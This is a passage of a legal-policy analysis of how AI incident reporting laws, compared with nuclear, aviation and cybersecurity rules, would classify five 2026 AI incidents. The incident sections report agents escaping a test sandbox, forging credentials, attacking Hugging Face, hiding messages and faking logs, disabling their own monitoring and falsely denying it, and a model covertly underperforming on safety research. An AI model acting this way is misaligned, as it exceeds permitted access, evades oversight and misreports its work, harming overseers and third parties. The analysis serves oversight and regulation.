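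New York's definition is not always the narrowest of the three. It can require a report of deception during a test, as long as nobody designed the test to elicit it, while the database normally excludes model errors that stay within testing and have no consequences.

### Voluntary arrangements for developers

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched a voluntary reporting framework for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. According to the OECD's *Definition of AI Incidents* page, the framework is meant to encourage transparency and make companies' risk-reduction measures easier to compare. A company can serve those aims by describing its usual safety practices, whereas a critical safety incident report notifies an authority of a particular failure. Perset and colleagues treat the G7 framework as a separate mechanism and recommend studying how it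 aligns with the OECD's incident form.

The Hiroshima process covers "the most advanced AI systems", which makes it the first multilateral instrument to set its scope by capability, according to Schwab and colleagues. Defining scope this way avoids the arbitrary results of a computing threshold, but companies and governments may disagree about which systems are advanced enough to be covered.

The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is much more specific about incidents. It includes the reporting deadlines and the treatment of near misses described earlier.

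Some company commitments use definitions from legislation, so any gap in the statutory definition carries over. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Developers also need categories for sorting the alerts from their monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automated checks, including filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs during use and slower reviews of stored logs. Staff then have to separate false alarms from real incidents and decide how severe each incident is. The industry has no standard classification for this, so two companies might classify the same event differently. It also has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

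Automated checks also miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A company's definition may therefore include events that its monitoring would not detect.

### Reporting rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, few governments have turned any of these definitions into a complete reporting duty. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. They looked for duties to report events that would meet the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

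The August 2026 mapping contains 105 records on serious incident reporting. Twenty-seven are operative provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 are confirmed absences, where the researchers completed a search and found no such provision. One jurisdiction can account for several absences. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own but are subject to the EU's.

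The researchers consider a reporting duty complete if it specifies a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to file. Most of the 27 provisions name a body but leave the trigger, the deadline or both undefined. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, while others use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to future rules. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to file.

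Only three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian resolution that requires reports within 72 hours of harmful events involving generative AI in the courts. Outside the EU, no binding rule now in force requires companies that provide general-purpose models to report serious AI incidents.

Some governments rely on reporting systems that they built for other purposes. India, for example, has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations must report to its national cybersecurity team within six hours. This gives officials an established channel, but these rules may not cover failures specific to AI, such as a model deceiving its developer without causing a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious payment.

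India has also proposed a national AI incident database with no threat of a penalty attached to reporting. Schwab and colleagues found that India was the only jurisdiction in their sample to deliberately leave out a consequence. Such a database could use a wide definition without exposing companies to fines for misreading it, though companies would also have less reason to report embarrassing events.

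South Korea's guidelines for the financial sector come closest to the OECD's idea of a hazard. They call on financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could escalate into systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". A bank could therefore report a dangerous fault before anyone loses money. But the guidelines are voluntary, set no deadline in hours or days, and apply to a model's developer only if it is also a financial company.

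Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in their sample. Their method limits what this finding shows, because they did not count duties triggered only by hazards or near misses as serious incident reporting. They also excluded defence rules and voluntary industry commitments.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident by consequences that have happened, much as the OECD does, but also assesses whether countries share information about near misses. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

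## Whether events that injured nobody should count

Only one of the four events on New York's list, deception of the developer, can be reportable before anyone is harmed. A legislature that wanted earlier warning could add near misses, or precursors more generally. A precursor is an event that forms part of a sequence that could lead to disaster, such as the failure of a backup generator on a day when nobody needs it.

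### The argument for counting precursors

The argument has four premises:

1. Catastrophes are rare, so a regulator cannot learn enough from them alone.
2. Precursors are more common.
3. Precursors have the same causes as catastrophes.
4. Regulators can learn from reports of precursors and act on them.

All four hold reasonably well for nuclear power. American reactors had no core-damage accident between 2015 and 2024, but a decade without one would still occur about 5% of the time even if such accidents averaged three a decade. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors over the same ten years, which are roughly events or faults that add at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. These precursors give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) far more to study than a count of zero accidents.

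The argument for counting events that injured nobody doesn't depend much on how rare AI catastrophes will be, which nobody knows. If they turn out to be common, early warnings are worth even more. There is also less time to learn from a disaster in AI than in nuclear power. Reactors run for decades, so the lessons of one accident apply to reactors still in service, but a developer may have replaced a frontier model before investigators finish explaining what it did.

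Precursors to AI catastrophes are very likely more common than the catastrophes themselves, although nobody has counted them. A disaster on the scale the statutes describe usually requires several failures at once, and each of those failures can happen alone. One example of a precursor is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which California said fell short of its reporting threshold.

It is harder to show for AI than for nuclear power that harmless events share causes with serious accidents. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of how failures combine, so they can calculate how much one failure raises the chance of core damage. Hunter found that backup diesel generators were among the equipment that failed most often in precursors. The decade's two most serious precursors both began when a plant lost outside power, which is when it needs those generators.

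AI developers have no comparable models of how harmless events relate to later injuries, so the link has to be judged case by case. It is very strong when a nurse unplugs an infusion pump that is not following commands just in time, because the same fault would have injured the patient. It is also strong when someone steals model weights, because the thief already has what a later attack would require. It is much weaker when an AI model hides that it skipped some checks on a payroll program, because this may or may not have the same cause as hiding a cyberattack would.

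Even in nuclear power, some precursors matter far more than others. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the risk from all of them, so a rise or fall in the number of minor events may be weak evidence of how likely a major one is.

Whether a regulator can learn from precursors depends on what the reports contain. Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the current federal rule for nuclear plants, a written report must cover the cause of each failure, how staff discovered it, which other systems could have done the same job, planned corrections and any similar events at the plant. The NRC can demand more information about complex events. New York requires none of this, so if it added near misses without changing what reports must contain, officials would learn how many occurred but little about why.

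### A regime built on safety cases

Ortega (2025) argues in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that a definition of an AI incident should include near misses and other precursors, and should give a company's staff a clear procedure for deciding whether an event qualifies. Ortega draws both requirements from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, fields in which the worst accidents could kill thousands of people.

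Ortega argues that the OECD's definition of a "serious AI hazard" meets only the requirement on precursors, because "could plausibly lead to" harm does not provide a clear procedure for identifying hazards. Suppose a developer learns that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that overloads a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If the staff on duty know nothing about water systems, they may be unable to tell whether the attack could plausibly hurt anyone.

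Ortega's alternative relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supports those with evidence such as test results. A developer would have to write a "national security case" of this kind before releasing a frontier system, and an incident would be any event that "weakens a claim" in it.

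For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise to intercept and alter communications within critical infrastructure. It then discovers that the model is coaching a user through such an attack on an electricity substation. This contradicts the claim, so the developer must report it within 24 hours, whether or not the attack succeeds. The agency could help contain the attack, investigate its causes using the company's records and the model itself, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. These powers go well beyond those in the state reporting laws, and they would address the problem of reports that contain too little detail to learn from.

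Ortega admits in a footnote that the proposal rewards developers for making as few claims as possible. Suppose Norvale, the invented developer, lists 40 specific things its model cannot do, while a competitor lists three. The same failure could then count as an incident at Norvale but not at the competitor, and Norvale would report more because it had been more thorough. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as one that the system "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". An event that fell outside the narrow claims would then probably weaken a broad one.

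But broad claims bring back much of the vagueness the proposal is meant to remove, because staff would have to decide whether an event bears on what is "unacceptable". Ortega also doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. Suppose Norvale is 95% confident in a claim, and then an event occurs that is twice as likely if the claim is false. Its confidence should fall to about 90%. If the event is only 5% more likely when the claim is false, confidence should fall to about 94.8%. Both events weaken the claim, but only the first seems worth an urgent call to the government.

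The regime also applies only to publicly deployed systems, though Ortega notes that safety cases could in principle cover internal use. As proposed, it would not cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer during internal use, though New York's law can.

### What nuclear, aviation and cybersecurity rules require

Ortega's comparison with nuclear power is broadly accurate. Plants must report any event that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove leftover heat, control a radioactive release or limit the consequences of an accident. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while a parallel cooling system was out for maintenance. The plant lost the cooling function for four minutes, until staff reopened the valve. It still reported the event, which the NRC's analysts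 judged to be of very low significance.

The rule is narrower than Ortega's account of it, because a plant need not report the failure of a single component under this provision if backup equipment in the same system was working. The rule also requires more judgement than Ortega suggests, because plants must separately report conditions that "significantly degraded plant safety" and must decide what counts as significant.

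The NRC has rejected a reporting duty that depends on a company's own safety documents. Nuclear plants once had to report whenever "any engineered safety feature" came into operation. Most commenters wanted each plant to apply this only to equipment that its own safety analysis classified that way. The NRC replied in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) that these classifications were inconsistent. Several plants did not classify their emergency diesel generators as safety features, even though the generators were highly important to safety. The NRC instead put a common list of systems in the rule. A regime based on each AI developer's claims would risk the same inconsistency.

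The aviation rules support Ortega too, but they separate what counts as an incident from what an operator must report. eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an incident as an occurrence, other than an accident, that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". That could include almost any malfunction. But operators only have to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately about accidents and a fixed list of serious incidents. Many of the listed incidents, such as an airliner landing on a taxiway, can happen without hurting anyone.

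Cybersecurity law takes a position between requiring injury and including near misses. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, known as CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, as Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) explains. The reports go to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), CISA's proposed definition covers an incident with any one of four effects:

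- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant disruption to operations
- a significant compromise through a third party.

None of these effects requires an injury, so the theft of a frontier model's weights would probably qualify as a loss of confidentiality if the rule covered the developer. An attack that the company's defences blocked would not qualify, because it had no effect. CISA expected to finish the rule in September 2026, but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

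| Field | Reportable even if nobody is hurt | Not reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A plant loses a cooling function for four minutes | One pump fails while its backup in the same system works |
| Aviation | More than half of an aircraft's main electronic displays go blank | The displays flicker but remain usable |
| Cybersecurity, as proposed | An intruder copies a large amount of confidential data | Defences stop an intruder before any effect |

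All three fields therefore require companies to report some events that injured nobody, but none requires them to report every event that could have caused harm.

### Objections to near-miss reporting

Critics of near-miss reporting have good reason to worry about vague triggers. In 1999 the NRC proposed that nuclear plants report any component whose ability to do its safety job was "significantly degraded" if the problem could affect similar components. Most commenters objected strongly, arguing that plants would interpret the words differently and would have to screen every component failure. The NRC kept the idea but changed the wording to "could have prevented" a safety function, a phrase borrowed from an older provision. In advice to the commissioners, NRC staff considered the phrase clear because plants had applied it successfully for many years.

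AI has no such history, so borrowing the phrase would not carry over the shared understanding of what it means. A list of specific reportable events would immediately reduce the uncertainty. Published examples of events that do and don't qualify would help with cases the list leaves to judgement.

The volume of reports is a more serious problem for AI than for reactors. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day and its filters flag one in a million as possibly dangerous. That one developer would have 36,500 possible near misses a year, and reviewing them at an hour each would take about twenty full-time staff. The NRC received 165 event reports from all American power reactors in 2024 and screened out 85% of them at the first stage. Sidhu and colleagues note that sorting through alerts is already a significant burden within AI companies. A law firm's alert, *CISA Reopens Comment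 Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), reports that commenters on CIRCIA likewise warned that the proposed definition would flood CISA with reports of low-impact events.

Reporting rules could grade events by severity, so that a developer reports serious near misses individually and sends only yearly totals for minor ones. Aviation has a similar system, in which operators must notify the NTSB of a listed incident at once but write a full report only if the NTSB asks for it.

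The NTSB's experience also suggests that a regulator can start with a wide duty and narrow it later. In 2008 the agency proposed that operators report certain warnings from collision-avoidance equipment, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Five of the six commenters feared an unmanageable number of reports. The agency replied in the Federal Register (2010) that this was "not a persuasive rationale", because a large number of serious incidents would itself be a safety problem. It required reports of warnings that pilots needed to follow to avoid a substantial risk of collision, and of all such warnings in class A airspace, where controllers must keep aircraft strictly separated.

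After reviewing the reports it received, the NTSB dropped the class A requirement and kept the one based on collision risk. Its *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2015) explains that the data had been useful but that the agency could now achieve the same safety aim with fewer reports. New York's legislature, by contrast, narrowed its definition before developers had filed any reports.

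The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason to resist counting these events. If Norvale reports that its model ignored a nurse and the same fault later kills a patient, the patient's family could use the report to show that Norvale knew about the danger. Without a report, an event that injured nobody would have led to no legal claim and perhaps left no document. One commenter raised a similar concern with the NTSB, saying that pilots might not report incidents without the protection that voluntary programs offer. The agency answered that it presumed good faith and did not intend to use the reports to prompt enforcement.

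Statutory protection would be more reliable than a statement of intention. A legislature could bar courts from admitting a near-miss report as evidence against the company or employee that filed it, while leaving the underlying logs available to injured people. This would remove much of the penalty for reporting candidly, though lawyers would still argue about which material belongs to the protected report and which is underlying evidence.

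Reports could also expose dangerous information. A useful account of a near miss might describe a still-working way around a model's safeguards, and a government office holding such accounts from every developer would be an attractive target for hackers. Commenters on CIRCIA raised a related concern about collecting sensitive information from companies that had been attacked. The state AI laws already exempt reports from public-records requests, and officials could let a developer withhold the technical details until it had fixed the weakness.

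Making reports anonymous would protect companies further but make the reports much less useful. Five commenters wanted the NTSB to rely on existing confidential, voluntary programs, and the agency refused because it could not investigate an event from records with the identifying details removed. Confidential reports that name the developer are the better compromise for AI, because they let officials ask the developer follow-up questions.

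The most difficult objection is that a duty to report near misses gives companies a reason to monitor their models less, and no outsider would notice if they did. New York's deception provision reduces this incentive by excluding deliberate tests, and the nuclear rule does the same by excluding cases where safety systems operate as part of a planned test. Neither exclusion reduces the incentive to monitor less during ordinary use.

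Better wording cannot solve this problem. The NRC has at least two staff at every nuclear plant, as Ortega describes, and doesn't rely entirely on what plants choose to report. One of the ten precursors Hunter counted for 2024 came from an inspection finding, and the plant had filed no event report. A near-miss duty for AI would need something comparable, such as log inspections or minimum standards for monitoring. Otherwise, the most careful developers would look the most dangerous because they would file the most reports.

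### Wording between the extremes

A legislature that wants to include some precursors can word the definition in several ways. New York's dropped definition of "safety incident" required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. The current deception provision requires "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A legislature could also cover events that "could have led to" death or serious injury, or adopt a fixed list of events.

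The table applies each wording to events at Norvale as if that wording were the whole test. The invented list has three entries: someone copies a model's weights without permission, a model continues after an authorised person orders it to stop, and a filter for questions about weapons fails for more than an hour.

| Event, with nobody hurt | "Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | "Materially increased" risk | "Could have led to" death or serious injury | Fixed list |
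|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights of Norvale's most capable model | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| A nurse unplugs a disobedient infusion pump | Doubtful, because one ward reveals little about mass harm | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A filter for questions about biological weapons is off for a week | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| A model hides that it skipped checks on a payroll program | Arguable | Probably not | No | No |
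| Copies of a model secretly cooperate to get round a limit on their computing power | Probably | Arguable | Unclear | No |
| **How easily a developer can predict the answer** | Poorly | Poorly, though trivial events are easier to dismiss | Fairly well for physical accidents, poorly for other events | Very well |

"Demonstrable evidence" is the broadest wording for signs of a large disaster, because any increase in risk is enough. Adding "materially" excludes the smallest increases but leaves developers to choose a baseline. Neither wording helps much with a near miss that threatened only one or two people, since both are about the risk of mass harm.

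"Could have led to" covers those smaller events, but its breadth depends on how many other things would have had to happen differently to cause harm. The pump would have caused an injury if the nurse had just been slower. For the stolen weights to kill someone, the thief would have to find a buyer, the buyer would have to plan an attack and the attack would have to work. A statute could limit the phrase to events where only chance or a last-minute intervention prevented the harm, though this would probably exclude the theft. The NTSB's "substantial risk of collision" is a narrower version of the same idea. The agency conceded that its wording was somewhat subjective and gave examples, such as two aircraft reaching the same altitude during an encounter.

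A fixed list is much easier to apply, but it covers only what its drafters foresaw. It omits the cooperating copies, which might be the most alarming event in the table. Drafting each entry also takes technical care. The NTSB first proposed that operators report the loss of more than half of an aircraft's "certified electronic primary displays", then realised that this could cover the failure of a single temperature gauge, and named particular display systems instead. An agency can correct such mistakes through its own rules, although the 2010 additions took the NTSB 15 months from proposal to publication. New York's four events are in a statute, so DIGIT might exceed its power to implement the law if it added a fifth by rule.

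The nuclear rule seems the most promising model for an AI law. It lists some reportable events, then adds anything that could have stopped certain safety functions from working. An AI law could do the same and name the functions itself: keeping weights secure, stopping a model on command, monitoring what it does and blocking help with weapons. A developer then couldn't reduce what it has to report by making fewer claims. Staff would have to judge whether a safeguard would have worked if someone had needed it, which is usually easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The cooperating copies would be reportable if they had also evaded Norvale's monitoring.

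Such a law could also adopt the nuclear exemption for a single failure with a working backup, which would prevent many trivial reports. Regulators would need to apply it carefully, because AI safeguards often share weaknesses. A prompt that defeats one filter may also defeat a second filter trained on similar data. The NRC handles the equivalent problem by requiring a report when a single cause disables two independent parts of a safety system.

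## The definitions applied to the AI incidents of 2026

Five of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show how the legal definitions apply to real events. None of the five is known to have caused death or physical injury, so all of them fall outside New York's limbs on model weights and loss of control. Most of the remaining doubt is about limb (d), which covers a model that deceives its developer.

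Only one official classification under the state laws is public. In August, California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The other classifications below apply the statutory wording to published facts and have no official standing. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, but California's identical list of events was in force during all of the incidents.

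### The five incidents

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, called ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. Agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They then looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

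Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

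Anthropic's Claude models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

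In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister considered its direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

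The fourth incident happened inside OpenAI, which in October described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, where an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but had no satisfying explanation.

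The fifth incident involved poor work on safety research by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with this research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and 16% on the others. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) links the lower success rate to the model's ethical doubts about the work, but the company did not find the exact cause.

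### Results under each definition

A plain "yes" or "no" in the table means that the published facts make the answer clear. Where the answer depends on a disputed word or phrase, the cell quotes it. The answers assume that every model passes the relevant computing threshold.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Claude intrusions | Medicare portal | Weakened monitoring | GPT-6 Astra's poor work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
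| Limb (a), model weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limb (b), catastrophic risk | Probably not: "materialization" | Probably not: "materialization" | Probably not: "materialization" | No | No |
| Limb (c), loss of control | No | No | No | No | No |
| Limb (d), deception | Arguable: "deceptive techniques", "materially increased" | No | No, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI | Arguable for the agent that denied it: "to subvert", "materially increased"; no for the other | Probably not: "controls", "materially increased" |
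| New York's earlier "safety incident" | Yes | Probably: "demonstrable evidence" | Probably: "demonstrable evidence" | Probably: "critical failure", "demonstrable evidence" | Arguable: "demonstrable evidence" |
| EU "serious incident" | Arguable: "serious" | Arguable: "serious" | Probably not: "serious" | No | No |

The part of the definition that covers loss of control excludes far more than these five events. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if all of those events were a "loss of control" in the statute's sense, OpenAI would have had to report under this part only those that killed or injured someone.

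Limb (b) covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The Hugging Face agents did some harm by carrying out a cyberattack with no human directing them, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. On the strict reading, the attack does not qualify, because nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. On the wider reading, it could qualify if a loss of that size was a foreseeable and material risk. Many companies download models and data from Hugging Face, and an intruder with administrator-level access might have tampered with those files. But the agents were looking for test answers, so it is hard to show that such a loss was likely enough.

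The malicious package that Claude uploaded raises a similar question, because other people's programs might have installed it. The Medicare breach is an even weaker candidate because its direct effects were minor.

### The earlier New York text and the European definition

New York's earlier definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The agents entered the company's servers without being asked to, the sandbox, a technical control, failed critically, and the intrusion was demonstrable evidence that a model could commit a damaging cyberattack by itself.

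That definition might also have required a report before the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using the package service to leave each other messages and to get into other parts of the network. The responders decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the service, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. If the facts known on 5 July were enough for a reasonable belief that a safety incident had occurred, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. Officials could then have asked why OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July, though a report alone would not have stopped them.

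The Claude intrusions fit the earlier definition less clearly. The testers had asked the models to hack, so Anthropic could argue that the models were doing what a user requested. The configuration error is a better basis for a report because it can be treated as a critical failure of a control. The weakening of OpenAI's monitoring by agents also fits best as a failure of a control, although a brief or partial gap in monitoring might not be "critical". GPT-6 Astra's poor work could count as behaviour that no user had requested, but a lower completion rate on coding tasks is only indirect evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties.

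The European definition is harder to apply to break-ins than to injuries. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, and Herbosch and Bastians argue that it had to. Stealing private code and credentials might count as serious harm to property. If the agents obtained personal data, the attack might also have infringed EU data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. The Code of Practice's disputed category for serious cybersecurity breaches might apply too.

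The AI Act may not cover the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI calls an internal research prototype. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of a general-purpose model. That exclusion would not settle whether the Act applies to the incident, because agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. A company's decision to file a report is weak evidence of a legal duty, since a cautious company may report an event that falls outside the definition.

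The Medicare breach exposed an Australian government health system. The Act's provision on fundamental rights refers to obligations under EU law, so an intrusion into Australian records would ordinarily fall outside it. A breach of a similar portal in France or Germany would be much more likely to qualify.

### Whether OpenAI was the target of deception

Limb (d) requires a model to deceive its own developer. The Claude intrusions clearly do not meet it, because Anthropic found no concealment. The Medicare agent broke into a government's system, but that would count under limb (d) only if the agent also deceived OpenAI.

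The Hugging Face incident is harder because the agents also attacked OpenAI. On 26 June, an agent gave OpenAI's package service a forged access token with an invalid signature, and the service wrongly returned a valid token with administrator privileges. In July, agents stole a signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials. A forged credential misleads the software that checks it, much as a fake badge misleads a guard, so it could count as a deceptive technique against the company that runs the software.

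But most hacking involves some trickery. If every forged token counted as deception, limb (d) would cover nearly any break-in by a model into its developer's network, and the word "deceptive" would exclude very little. A more natural test is whether the model misled the people or programs that were supposed to be monitoring it.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did this as well. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. If OpenAI's monitoring relied on those logs, the case closely resembles the hypothetical in which Norvale's model hid its collection of passwords for an electricity grid. If the false entries only made a test answer look legitimate, the agents deceived OpenAI about the test result but did not necessarily subvert its monitoring.

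The messages are weaker evidence than the logs. Agents at first wrote notes to one another in ordinary files, using credentials OpenAI had given them. After the company rebuilt the package service, which erased the notes, agents began putting messages in folder names. They might have been trying to avoid notice, or folder names might have been the easiest channel still open to them.

Entering Hugging Face's servers does not count towards this part of the definition, however deceptive the methods, because the company deceived was Hugging Face. One agent uploaded a specially built dataset that caused the servers to expose their credentials.

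### Whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit this behavior"

Limb (d), which covers deception, does not apply to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so the exclusion depends on what the test was for. The other limbs have no such exclusion, and an injury during a safety test could still be reportable under one of them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described a broader exclusion than the statute contains when it concluded that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

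"This behavior" most naturally refers to what the limb has just described, deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. ExploitGym had a different purpose, which OpenAI's technical report describes as measuring whether a model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities. The report calls the agents' actions unintended, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the group had "diverged" from the original challenge.

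OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites models to defeat security controls, and that it removed safeguards to see how far the models could go. On this reading, "this behavior" means subverting controls in general. The purpose of the exclusion supports this reply somewhat, since a reporting duty could discourage companies from testing for hacking as well as for deception.

But the sandbox was part of the test's design. OpenAI wanted the models to attack the software it had given them, and built the sandbox to keep them from attacking anything else. A model that breaks out does something the test was designed to prevent. The exclusion still protects a company that sets up a fake sandbox to see whether a model will lie to get out, because the company is testing for that escape.

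Some of the earlier activity was unrelated to a hacking test. In May, an agent on an ordinary training task left a note asking other agents to upload a protein database file that it needed but could not reach. Training is not obviously an "evaluation", so the exclusion would probably not cover deception during training. But the note would not be reportable under this part of the definition anyway, because asking for a file is not deceptive.

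The exclusion probably does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, so the main remaining disputes are about the nature of the false logs and how much risk they revealed.

### Whether over-persistence is deception

The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to limb (d) than those that attacked Hugging Face, because the monitoring was the developer's own and one of the agents made a false statement about what it had done. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that, according to California's complaint, the agents were internally deployed, which suggests that they were doing real work and not taking a test.

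OpenAI's suggestion of "benign" over-persistence would explain why an agent weakened the monitoring, but it would not exclude the event from the statute. An agent can subvert monitoring on purpose as a step towards finishing a harmless task, and limb (d) has no exception for a harmless final goal.

Persistence matters more to whether there was any deception. An agent that openly switches off a monitor has not deceived anyone, so the second agent's conduct, which involved no false denial, falls outside this part of the definition. The conduct of the agent that made a false denial is harder to classify, because the agent had already weakened the monitoring by then and so did not get past the control by deception.

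The words "to subvert" have two possible readings in that situation. On the narrow reading, the agent must use the deception to defeat the control, so a later lie does not count. On the wider reading, a lie also subverts the monitoring if it keeps the monitoring weak or misleads staff who are checking it. The wider reading makes better sense if the monitoring was still weakened when the agent denied responsibility, because the denial could have delayed the repair. If staff had already restored the monitoring, the narrow reading is stronger.

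A false denial might also be a mistake, and a mistake would not be "deceptive" if the word requires something like a purpose. Persistence does little to explain the denial, unless admitting the change would have led someone to interrupt the task. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation, so the question of purpose remains open. Under New York's law, a developer in that position might not be able to wait for an answer, because the facts it already had might be enough to start the 72-hour period.

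The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent can persist while aware of a limit. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already worked out the required answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. In its reasoning, one agent described using a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to finding a solution. This is evidence of deliberate rule-breaking, though not by itself of deception.

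### Whether the risk materially increased

Even a clear deception is reportable only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's own description of the Hugging Face incident makes that increase in risk difficult to deny. The company called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. The definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, two of which are cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control.

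The company also argues in its technical report that the safeguards on its released products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is weaker evidence of risk to the public from those products. But the statutory definition also covers risk from developing a model and using it internally, so stronger safeguards on released versions do not fully settle whether the incident meets the definition.

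The deception itself must also demonstrate the increase in risk under this limb. Most of the evidence of danger at Hugging Face came from the agents' skill at hacking and their willingness to work together. The false logs add to that evidence only if they made the attack harder to detect or stop.

Whether the weakened monitoring was a critical safety incident depends on what the agents could have done while unmonitored. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI believed its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If agents running on a similar model had internet access, a gap in monitoring could materially increase risk. If they were using a weaker model on an isolated machine, it probably would not. An incident report would be the obvious place to provide these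 facts, but the developer has to assess them before it knows whether it must file one.

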